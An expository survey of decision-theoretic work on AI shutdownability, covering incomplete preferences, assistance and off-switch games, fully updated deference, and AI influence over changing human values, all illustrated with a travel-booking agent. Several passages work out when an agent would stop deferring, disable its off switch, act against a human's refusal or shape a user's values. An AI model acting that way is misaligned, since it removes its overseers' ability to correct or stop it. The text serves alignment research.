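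Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. The agent also stays consistent over time. If a plan is acceptable now, it remains acceptable later, and the agent later accepts only continuations it would have approved earlier.

The proofs assume a finite decision tree, stable preferences and precise credences. The preferences need not be transitive, but they cannot contain a cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next. For an agent that makes a new plan at each step, the proofs also assume that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This would fail if an airline predicted whether the agent would accept a later offer and set today's fares accordingly. The proofs do not need this assumption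 for an agent that works backwards from its last choice.

So an agent can avoid dominated strategies without complete preferences. But if it does so by remembering its past, it might come to act as if its preferences had no gaps.

### Does the rule fill the gaps?

Once the booking agent has turned down the discounted train for the flight, it will always refuse the full-fare train, so it now appears to prefer the flight. As the agent's past choices accumulate, they might determine how it chooses between more and more pairs of options, until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

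He answers that an agent can choose an option without its preferences requiring that choice. He imagines a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once it walks towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone to the water. Similarly, if an investigator gave the booking agent a fresh choice between the flight and the full-fare train, without ever offering the discounted train, it could choose either. An agent that really preferred the flight would choose it every time.

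This answer covers agents that know what choices may lie ahead, and Petersen argues for it conceptually rather than proving it as a theorem. He does prove theorems for agents that receive unexpected offers. If the new offers include no new outcomes, no gaps are filled. If they do, some gaps may close. But suppose the outcomes fall into groups, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes within a group and none across groups. Then at least as many outcomes as there are groups remain open to free choice, however many offers the agent receives.

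The theorem fits POST-agency better than it fits the traveller. Under POST, all lives of the same length form a group, and the agent does not rank lives of different lengths. The theorem does not apply to the traveller because her options do not form separate groups in this way. She does not rank the ordinary train against the flight, but she would prefer a free train with a bed to either. The free train would therefore belong in a group with each of them, even though those two cannot share a group.

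Wentworth raised a different objection in a comment on Petersen's article. He argued that an agent that picks a plan at the outset and sticks to it has, in effect, completed its preferences immediately instead of gradually. Whether it can be shut down depends on how it behaves, not on which other plans it could have picked. If it happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it might then defend that plan. Petersen replied that his rule is only one part of a shutdownable agent, and that Thornley's further conditions govern whether the agent would interfere with the button.

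### Contracts that complete preferences

In 2019, Wentworth argued that a committee with gaps in its preferences need not lose anything. He changed his mind after a counterargument from the AI researcher Nate Soares, which Wentworth and Lorell set out in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They claim that the members can gain by signing a contract that fills the gaps.

Their own example concerns pizza toppings, but the mechanism also works for travel. Suppose half of all bookings start with the full-fare train and an offer to swap it for the flight. The other half start with the flight and an offer to swap it for the discounted train. Each booking has only one offer, so looking further ahead within a booking does not help. The agent has four possible policies, with these average scores:

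| Full-fare train | Flight | Thrift | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 6 | 5 |
| Swap | Swap | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| Keep | Swap | 8.5 | 3.25 |
| Swap | Keep | 4 | 7 |

If each member uses its veto, the committee will keep every ticket. Both members would do better under a contract in which the thrift member stops vetoing the flight and the comfort member stops vetoing the discounted train. The number of flights would stay the same, and discounted trains would replace full-fare ones. Under this contract, the committee ranks the discounted train above the flight and the flight above the full-fare train, so its preferences among the three have no gaps left.

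The contract needs adjusting when the offers are unbalanced. If four in five bookings start with the flight, dropping both vetoes cuts average comfort from 6.2 to 4.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw when the members sign. If the comfort member has only a one-in-four chance of losing its veto, the expected number of flights again stays the same. Average thrift then rises from 4.8 to 5, and average comfort from 6.2 to 6.3.

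A contract doesn't help in the original money pump, because a committee with vetoes keeps the discounted train without one. It does help the committee when the agent starts with the full-fare train and could get the discounted one by first trading for the flight. But an agent that uses Petersen's rule and knows both offers are coming gets the discounted train without a contract.

The case with four policies is harder to dismiss. An agent that chose a policy before seeing its ticket would reject keeping both tickets and could adopt any of the other three policies. But each of those three matches a single utility function. An agent that gave thrift 45% of the weight and comfort 55% would swap both tickets. Keeping the train and swapping the flight fits a heavier weight on thrift, and keeping the flight and swapping the train fits a heavier weight on comfort. No weighting makes keeping both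 tickets the best policy.

This supports Wentworth's point about behaviour, since an agent that commits to any of the three sensible policies acts as if it had complete preferences over these tickets. It is also consistent with Petersen's point, because the agent's preferences do not determine which policy it adopts, and two copies of the same agent could adopt different ones. Whether that freedom is useful depends on the application, and it would be little help to a developer who needed one particular agent to stay neutral about shutdown throughout its life.

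Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list its weak points. The members must agree on how likely each offer is. They also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd if the same members do both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this would make more sense if a designer or a training process set the agent's preferences beforehand. That would turn the argument into a prediction about training.

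### Would training make agents unexploitable?

Bales doubts that it would, even for axioms with a convincing money pump. An exploitable preference harms an agent only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to offer, or if events happen to produce the same trades. Satisfying the axioms also gives an agent little protection against a determined adversary, who could lie to the agent, threaten it or know more about the market.

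Removing exploitable preferences also has drawbacks. The effort could go into something more useful, such as teaching the agent to understand financial markets. An AI system with cyclic preferences might even object to fixing them in its successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that instead preferred A to C would pay to swap C for A, even though the original system prefers C. Company boards provide some evidence that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits. Majority votes can produce cycles even when each director's preferences are transitive, yet boards that vote this way survive in competitive markets.

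Bales also finds no true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of some disaster, but this is not a guaranteed loss. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict behaviour, although he leaves the matter open. Since any behaviour fits some utility function, he thinks the conclusion can't be used to predict anything until someone says which utility functions an AI system is likely to have.

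Bales considers weaker versions of the argument more promising. A theorist could drop continuity, or even completeness, and use a formal model that works without it, or could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. The theorist could also predict only that training will push advanced agents closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they often meet or that people could easily exploit. This prediction would be compatible with preference gaps that seldom leave the agent worse off.

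### Pressures that come from training

Training may close gaps in an agent's preferences for reasons unrelated to exploitation. In the example with four policies, the agent only has to abandon the policy of keeping both tickets to avoid losses. But a reward that gives each booking a single number also ranks the other three policies, unless some of them tie, and so pushes the agent towards one of them. The training data can also be biased towards complete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally collect preference data by making people choose between two alternatives, without letting them answer that the two are incomparable.

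The agent may have no reason to resist the change. An agent that prefers the train would do worse, by its current standards, if training made it prefer the flight. An agent with a gap between the two could acquire either preference without choosing anything it currently considers worse.

Developers can push the other way by rewarding agents for choosing at random, as researchers have done in gridworlds and small language models. They can also make agents safer without relying on gaps. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) argues that an agent can maximise expected utility and still have preferences about its own actions. For example, a trading agent could assign high utility to making the most profitable legal trade, and to making no trade when the most profitable one is illegal. Training such an agent might be harder, because profits arrive daily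 but court rulings take much longer. The post concludes that people should argue directly about which agents are easier to train, which are more competitive to deploy, and which would stay the same once AI systems do AI research.

Part of the question about preference gaps can be tested experimentally. A developer could train an agent to have a gap between two kinds of trip, train it further on ordinary booking tasks, and then lower one fare by a few dollars to see whether the gap remains.

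## How should an agent act when it is unsure what its goal is?

A traveller may have a complete goal but not have told the booking agent how much an hour of her time is worth to her. In that case, the agent can assign probabilities to the different things she might want and update them based on what she says and does.

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that she values an hour at $10 and at $50. The flight saves seven hours for an extra $180, so compared with the train it leaves her $110 worse off in the first case and $170 better off in the second. On average she is $30 better off flying, so the agent should book the flight if it has to choose now. It would do the same if it were certain that she valued an hour at $30. More generally, uncertainty about the reward function (the function that scores what happens at each step) only matters if the agent can reduce it. Hadfield-Menell,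 Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that cannot learn anything more about its reward function can replace its uncertainty with the average and behave identically.

Now the traveller pays $30 for a taxi that saves her an hour. Suppose people who value an hour at $50 would do this 90% of the time, and people who value it at $10 would do it 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the agent's credence that she values an hour at $50 rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. The flight's expected advantage rises to about $119.

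An agent that is unsure of its goal can still have complete preferences. Its credences determine how much weight each possible utility function gets, and if the functions share a common scale, such as dollars, those weights are enough to rank every pair of options. A multi-utility representation also uses several functions, but it doesn't assign them weights.

### Assistance games

The same four researchers defined the assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these components:

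- a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for how the state changes after each pair of actions
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, of which one, $\theta$, is the human's
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players share
- a prior probability distribution over the first state and $\theta$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ for later rewards.

Both players observe the state and each other's actions, and both know the prior. Only the human observes $\theta$. The two of them try to maximise

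$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The human and the robot share a reward, so the human has a reason to teach the robot, which has a reason to learn, although neither is written into the formula. For example, a traveller who knows the agent is watching might take the taxi partly to show it that she is in a hurry.

### The off-switch game

In the simplest useful assistance game, each player has one decision. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the off-switch game. It addresses the shutdown problem by making the robot uncertain about its goal, whereas POST-agency uses gaps in the agent's preferences.

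Suppose the agent wants to buy a traveller a non-refundable flight. It thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the flight would suit her, which is worth +10 to her, and a 0.2 probability that it would ruin her plans, which is worth −20.

| The agent's move | Flight suits her (0.8) | Flight ruins her plans (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
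| Propose and wait, if she always judges rightly | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Deferring is best because the human blocks the action if it would be bad and allows it if it would be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this result more generally. If the human allows an action exactly when it does her no harm, deferring never has a lower expected utility than the agent's other options, and it has a strictly higher one whenever the agent assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

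This result depends on her answer reflecting her interests. If she approved 80% of proposals at random, deferring would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 expected from booking, so the agent should book without asking. Similarly, an agent that believes its off switch is pressed at random has a reason to disable it.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the traveller gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the flight is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

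$$0.8(1-e)(10) + 0.2e(-20) = 8 - 12e$$

This falls below 4, the value of booking without asking, once $e$ exceeds 1/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which mistakes are more likely when less is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's unreliability. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

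### Fully updated deference

The agent's willingness to defer shrinks as it learns. Here is the same flight at three levels of confidence:

| Credence that the flight suits her | Value of booking without asking | Value of deferring | Error rate above which the agent stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

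Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.99 that the flight suits the traveller, who errs 3% of the time, and she says no. A mistaken refusal of a good flight (0.99 × 0.03) is about three times as likely as a correct refusal of a bad one (0.01 × 0.97). The agent therefore concludes that the flight probably suits her, and booking it against her wishes still has a positive expected utility of about 2.6.

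An agent that defers to humans because it is uncertain about its goal will stop deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn, and will then act like any agent with a fixed goal. Critics in AI safety call this the problem of fully updated deference. If the agent is completely certain, any chance of human error is enough to make it stop deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a matching result for several models of human error. When the human is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. The paper warns developers against estimating people's preferences with machine learning models that leave out uncertainty.

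The agent might also stop deferring while it is still unsure, if it has another way to learn. With a credence of 0.8 and an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 6.8. Disabling the switch and reading the traveller's email would be worth 7.88 if the agent then judged correctly 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information.

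Developers could try to keep the agent unsure by making it discount what it observes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but help less, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

If an agent's confidence is justified, its independence does little damage. An agent that is 99.9% sure and right 999 times in 1,000 can reasonably stop asking about every booking, but one that is equally confident and wrong is dangerous.

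### When the true goal is not among the hypotheses

Bayes' rule can only move credence between hypotheses the agent already has. Suppose the booking agent considers only that the traveller wants the cheapest trip or that she wants the fastest, but she actually wants to avoid flying because of the emissions. She picks a $60 train over a $240 flight, then a $45 train over a $150 flight, and each choice makes the agent more confident that she wants the cheapest trip. When the options are a $40 flight and a $90 train, it proposes the flight. She refuses. Neither hypothesis can explain her refusal except as a mistake, so the agent may treat it as one.

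More evidence does not help an agent whose hypotheses about its goal are all wrong, because it only makes the agent more confident in the best of them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a similar result by the AI researcher Ryan Carey, in which a robot in an assistance game can remain impossible to correct if it has a wrong prior about the human's values or rationality.

A wrong prior can cause trouble even when the agent's hypotheses include the right one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. The human wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, while shape B needs one beside it and one on top.

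The robot assumes that the human acts as if she were building alone. A human who wants A must place her block beside the stack. One who wants B could put it in either place, so she would put it beside the stack half the time. If the robot's credence in A was $b$, then after seeing a block go beside the stack it becomes

$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

For $b$ = 0.3 this is only 0.46, so the robot still expects B and puts its block on top, completing B. If the human puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block beside the stack and completes B anyway. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, a human who wants A cannot get it, however rational the robot assumes she is.

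Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot read the human's action as a signal. A human who wants B and knows how the robot will respond does slightly better by putting her block on top, so a block beside the stack must mean A. A robot that reasons this way builds the right shape from any starting credence strictly between 0 and 1. The solution takes little computation, but it requires that every goal has its own signal and that the human loses nothing by signalling. It doesn't solve the earlier problem, because a human who wanted a third shape would have no signal for it.

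### Neth's objection to the guarantee

Stuart Russell, who helped create the off-switch game, considers its theorem an important step towards provably beneficial AI. The philosopher Sven Neth disputes that the proof covers realistic agents. His paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not defer to us even if it is unsure of our preferences.

An agent that is unsure what its goal is might not value learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, but his proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its credences correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid information because evidence can mislead. Agents that use sets of probabilities may also avoid it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general,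 so a sophisticated agent would have reason to doubt that it will always update correctly.

Neth's other reason is that the human's answer may be misleading, which applies even to an agent that satisfies all of Good's assumptions. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Deferring to her is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences, but once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking. Alice could give a misleading answer because she mishears the question, lies, or deceives herself about what she likes.

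The example separates learning from deferring, which the original paper treated as closely analogous. Rob never loses by hearing Alice's answer, so it still values learning. Deferring also commits Rob to acting on that answer. With a 2% error rate, Rob would listen to Alice and then book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth considers the reply that Rob is right not to defer to unreliable answers. He agrees that this is rational given Rob's prior, but that prior may be wrong. The off-switch game was attractive because nobody knows how to write down a correct reward function, and a correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to write down. Another reply is that an error rate above 1% is pessimistic, but Neth answers that a confident enough Rob would stop deferring at any error rate above zero. Developers could instead build Rob to ignore the possibility of misleading answers,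 but it would then misunderstand people, which would make it worse at many tasks and could cause other failures to defer.

Agents that are unsure of their goals might still defer to humans almost always. Neth answers that a single failure to defer could do irreversible harm, as when an agent carries out a climate plan that turns the sky permanently orange, and that misleading signals are common enough that nobody should assume failures will be rare. He doesn't estimate how common failures would be. His argument refutes the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, and much of it extends what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown about human error. It leaves open whether uncertainty makes agents safer than a fixed goal would.

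*The Veto Variable* describes another way to get deference, suggested by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Developers could reward deference and penalise avoiding shutdown during training, which might produce a stable disposition to accept correction. Such an agent would not need to be unsure of its goal, but its deference would depend on how well the training carried over to new situations.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

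In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption and find that the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. For instance, the booking agent may have read a message saying that the traveller's meeting has moved to a hotel beside the airport. The traveller hasn't seen it, so she would sensibly refuse the flight. If the agent can't pass the message on, she is better off when it books without asking.

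Garber and colleagues find that more communication between the human and the robot never reduces the expected payoff, but that a limited channel can make the robot defer less often. The frequency of deference is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent serves someone. An outside observer would struggle to apply this, though, because an agent with a mistaken goal would also claim to know something the human doesn't. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) sets out the general model, in which each player sees only part of the situation and chooses actions based on everything it has seen and done so far.

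### Solving larger games

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals, because the robot has to plan for every goal the human might have and everything it might learn. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, using a version of the video game Minecraft. The human and the assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the plan. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell can hold one of ten block types (counting air). Both players gain one point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

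PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to keep the human from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. One neural network makes four predictions: which actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs in each cell, and what the human will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and pick an action. To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated human. Assistants trained with a perfectly or nearly rational one did worst, and the researchers chose one that combined planning with imitation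 of real players.

They compared the result with an assistant that learned by imitating an expert human helper, much as developers teach a language model to imitate written answers. Over many test houses with the simulated human, the averages were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
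| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house with each kind of help. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections too. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks.

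This is good evidence that an agent can be useful while unsure of its goal. It is weaker evidence about safety, since the game has no off switch and the true goal is always a house that the assistant's predictions can represent. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it, and another model would judge whether the task got done. Rewarding the assistant at the end of the conversation would give it a reason to ask questions early on.

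Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game that a human and an assistant play over many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both see the reward. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are already about 30 billion pairs of strategies. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

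The 63% is a worst case, and many games may go better. But the guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too. Her preferences may differ from round to round, but they can't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, as they might if the assistant's bookings shaped her taste in travel. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning when preferences do depend on earlier rounds.

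### Is there a definite goal to find?

All these games give the human a definite goal at each moment. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If the traveller has no settled preference between the train and the flight, she may pick the flight because the agent mentioned it first. The agent's hypotheses all assign some value to an hour of her time, so it takes her answer as evidence that the value is above $26. After a few more such answers, it could stop asking because it has become confident about a preference she never had.

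A richer set of hypotheses might fix part of this. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* includes cases where outcomes have several values instead of one, which allows for options the human can't compare. In these cases too, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. But the agent would still need some way to tell an incomplete preference from a noisy one.

The assumption is also doubtful when the agent serves several people. If the traveller wants comfort and her employer wants to save money, each has a reason to exaggerate. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such cases. They study a partial remedy in which people show what they want through choices that affect their own outcomes, so that misleading the robot means giving up something they want.

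Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot that forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants, because they argue that people's preferences change and that behaviour does not reveal them uniquely. The robot instead tries to increase people's power, which is roughly the number of different goals they could achieve. In the simplest case, someone who can reach any of $k$ goals for certain has a power of $\log_2 k$. A refundable ticket that lets the traveller take either the train or the flight gives her a power of 1, and a non-refundable one gives her 0. Developers would still have to specify which goals count as possible and how people make decisions. An agent with this objective would also tend to leave the final choice to the traveller, even though she may want the agent to choose for her.

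## How can goals that change over time be modelled?

In an assistance game, the robot's credences about the person's goal change, but the goal itself stays fixed. In reality, a person's goals can change even when the person learns nothing new about their options. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that people who are free to reconsider a plan will not, in general, stick to it, even when everything turns out as they expected.

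### Conflict between present and later preferences

Strotz's explanation depends on how people discount future rewards. Someone may care more about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, which matters as much to her in June as in August. She may also care less about it because it is months away, but this discount shrinks as the date approaches. Only discounting that depends on how far away the reward is in time can make her abandon a plan.

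Suppose the traveller has a voucher worth 10 if she redeems it tomorrow and 15 if she waits until the day after. She counts every future reward at half its value. Today she prefers to wait, since 7.5 beats 5. Tomorrow the 10 will be immediate and the 15 will still count as 7.5, so she will take the 10. Her preference reverses even though the voucher and her discounting rule stay the same.

If $\lambda(d)$ is the weight on a reward $d$ days away, the value at time $\tau$ of a series of rewards $c_t$ is

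$$V_\tau = \sum_{t \ge \tau} \lambda(t-\tau)\, u(c_t)$$

Strotz proved, for a continuous version of this formula, that a person is dynamically consistent, meaning that she always still wants to carry out her earlier plans, only if $\lambda(d) = k^d$ for some constant $k$. Each extra day of delay then reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. If $k$ is 0.8, waiting has the higher value both today (9.6 against 8) and tomorrow (12 against 10). Assistance games usually assume this kind of discounting, with $\gamma$ in place of $k$.

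Suppose the traveller can also redeem the voucher today for 6. How well she does by today's values depends on whether she foresees her change of mind and whether she can prevent it.

| The traveller | What she does | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Does not foresee the change | Plans to wait two days, then redeems for 10 tomorrow | 5 |
| Foresees it but cannot bind herself | Redeems for 6 today | 6 |
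| Can lock the voucher for a fee of 1 today | Pays the fee and gets 15 in two days | 6.5 |

Strotz called the first kind of person a spendthrift. The second follows what he called consistent planning, choosing the best plan among those she will actually carry out. The third precommits. Strotz's example was Christmas savings clubs, which people join despite low returns. He also admitted that he took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he would have liked to have.

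He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were certain of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are uncertain, they also pay to keep options open.

### Keeping options open

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus from which a person will later pick one item. Someone with a preference for flexibility considers a menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. A standard way to represent this is to average, over the tastes she might have, the value of the best item on the menu:

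$$V(M) = \sum_s p_s \max_{x \in M} u_s(x)$$

Here $M$ is the menu, $p_s$ is the probability that she will have taste $s$, and $u_s$ is her utility function if she does.

Suppose the traveller is equally likely to want the train or the flight on Friday. Whichever she wants will be worth 10 to her, and the other will be worth 0. A train ticket alone is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and so is a flight ticket alone. A ticket that lets her choose on Friday is worth 10. If she already knew she would want the train, the flexible ticket would be worth no more than the train ticket.

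Her choices between menus do not reveal how likely she thinks each taste is. Suppose instead that she has a two-thirds chance of wanting the train, which would then be worth 7.5, and a one-third chance of wanting the flight, which would then be worth 15. Each single ticket is still worth 5 and the flexible one 10. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) identifies this as a general problem with such representations and addresses it by observing how choices between menus vary with information. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) enriches the set of options to make the set of possible future tastes essentially unique. Its model also lets a person sometimes prefer to commit herself.

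The formula above cannot explain why the traveller pays to lock her voucher. Locking it removes an option, and in the formula an extra option never lowers the value of a menu. The formula scores each choice by the taste she will have when she makes it, but when she locks the voucher, she judges tomorrow's choice by the values she has today.

### Whose values should count?

Strotz doubted that respect for a consumer's own choices could determine which values should take priority, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". As a practical matter, he suggested trusting people's plans for dates that are not close, because a person deciding today how to divide her spending over the years after next faces no immediate temptation.

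*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) considers cases in which both what people care about and how they weigh delay change. In one example, Aneri is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values better. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and the police job would then suit her slightly better than the conservation job suits her now. She should join the police if what matters is how well her life satisfies whatever values she has at the time, but choose the conservation job if only her present values matter.

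The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values, as becoming a parent often does. Her work raises a difficulty for any method that averages over a person's possible future tastes. If an experience is unlike any she has had, a person may be unable to predict adequately how it would change what she cares about, and then she has no good probabilities to use in the average.

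Asking people afterwards whether they approve does not solve the problem either. Paul and Cass Sunstein criticised a test that counts a nudge, meaning a policy that steers people's choices without forcing them, as acceptable if the people it affects approve of it. If the nudge leads to a transformative experience, they may approve only because it changed their values. Pettigrew tries to replace this test with one based on his theory of changing selves.

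His theory treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and gives each outcome $o$ a weighted sum of their utilities:

$$U(o) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(o), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The person then maximises the expected value of $U$, using her present credences. Suppose Fernando can make a binding choice to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He favours this now but knows he will want to keep the money when he retires. If his present self rates donating 6 points above keeping the money, and his retired self rates it 9 points below, then with equal weights donating scores 1.5 points below keeping the money, so he should keep it. He should donate only if his present values get more than 60% of the weight.

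Pettigrew argues that people may reasonably give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to them, for instance through shared memories and values. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that on this theory rationality requires only that the weights add up to one, so the theory does not determine what Fernando should do. She adds the case of Fernanda, who now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but will later prefer to give it to charity. If Fernanda favoured closer selves, she would commit to the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. The theory can accommodate a rule that gives better values more weight, but that rule, rather than the theory itself, would then determine her choice.

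The weights also create a new inconsistency. If Fernando always favours the self closest to him, once he retires he will favour his retired values and want his money back. The theory also needs a common scale for different selves' utilities, as the worst-case rule does for thrift and comfort.

Some people want to change their values. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, thinks joking is a waste of time but would like to value frivolity a little more, and expects that spending time with his friend Gail would lead him to do so. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) concerns people who act for the sake of values they do not yet have. A student might take a music class to come to love music, though she cannot yet give that love as her reason. To represent such wishes, a utility function would have to score the values the person ends up with, as well as evenings with friends or hours of music.

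### When the AI can influence the person's goal

An AI assistant that serves someone whose values change faces the same choice between her selves, and its actions may also affect which values she comes to have. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has these components:

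- a set of states $S$ of the world and a set of actions $A$ for the AI
- a set $\Theta$ of the person's possible cognitive states, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and of the person
- a reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state $\theta$.

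Now $\theta$ can change, including through the AI's own action. If some course of action were best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the AI could simply follow it. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no such course exists.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment for cases where an AI can change what a person wants. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them, but if he saw them he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. Over three steps, an AI that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step would then get 100 from showing him conspiracy theories and 0 from leaving him alone.

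| Notion | Values that score the AI's behaviour | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can lock those values in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Rules out helping her improve on them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
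| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next step only | Allows quick forms of influence and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires a moral choice, and can still lead the person away from those values |
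| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Having an AI plan less far ahead does not reliably help. In Bob's case, the final-reward notion goes wrong even when the AI plans only one step ahead, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where a change of values is irreversible, a real-time reward favours causing that change if the planning period is long enough and the new values yield a higher average reward. But an AI that considers only the next step may show clickbait, which pleases the user now and disappoints her later. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid this.

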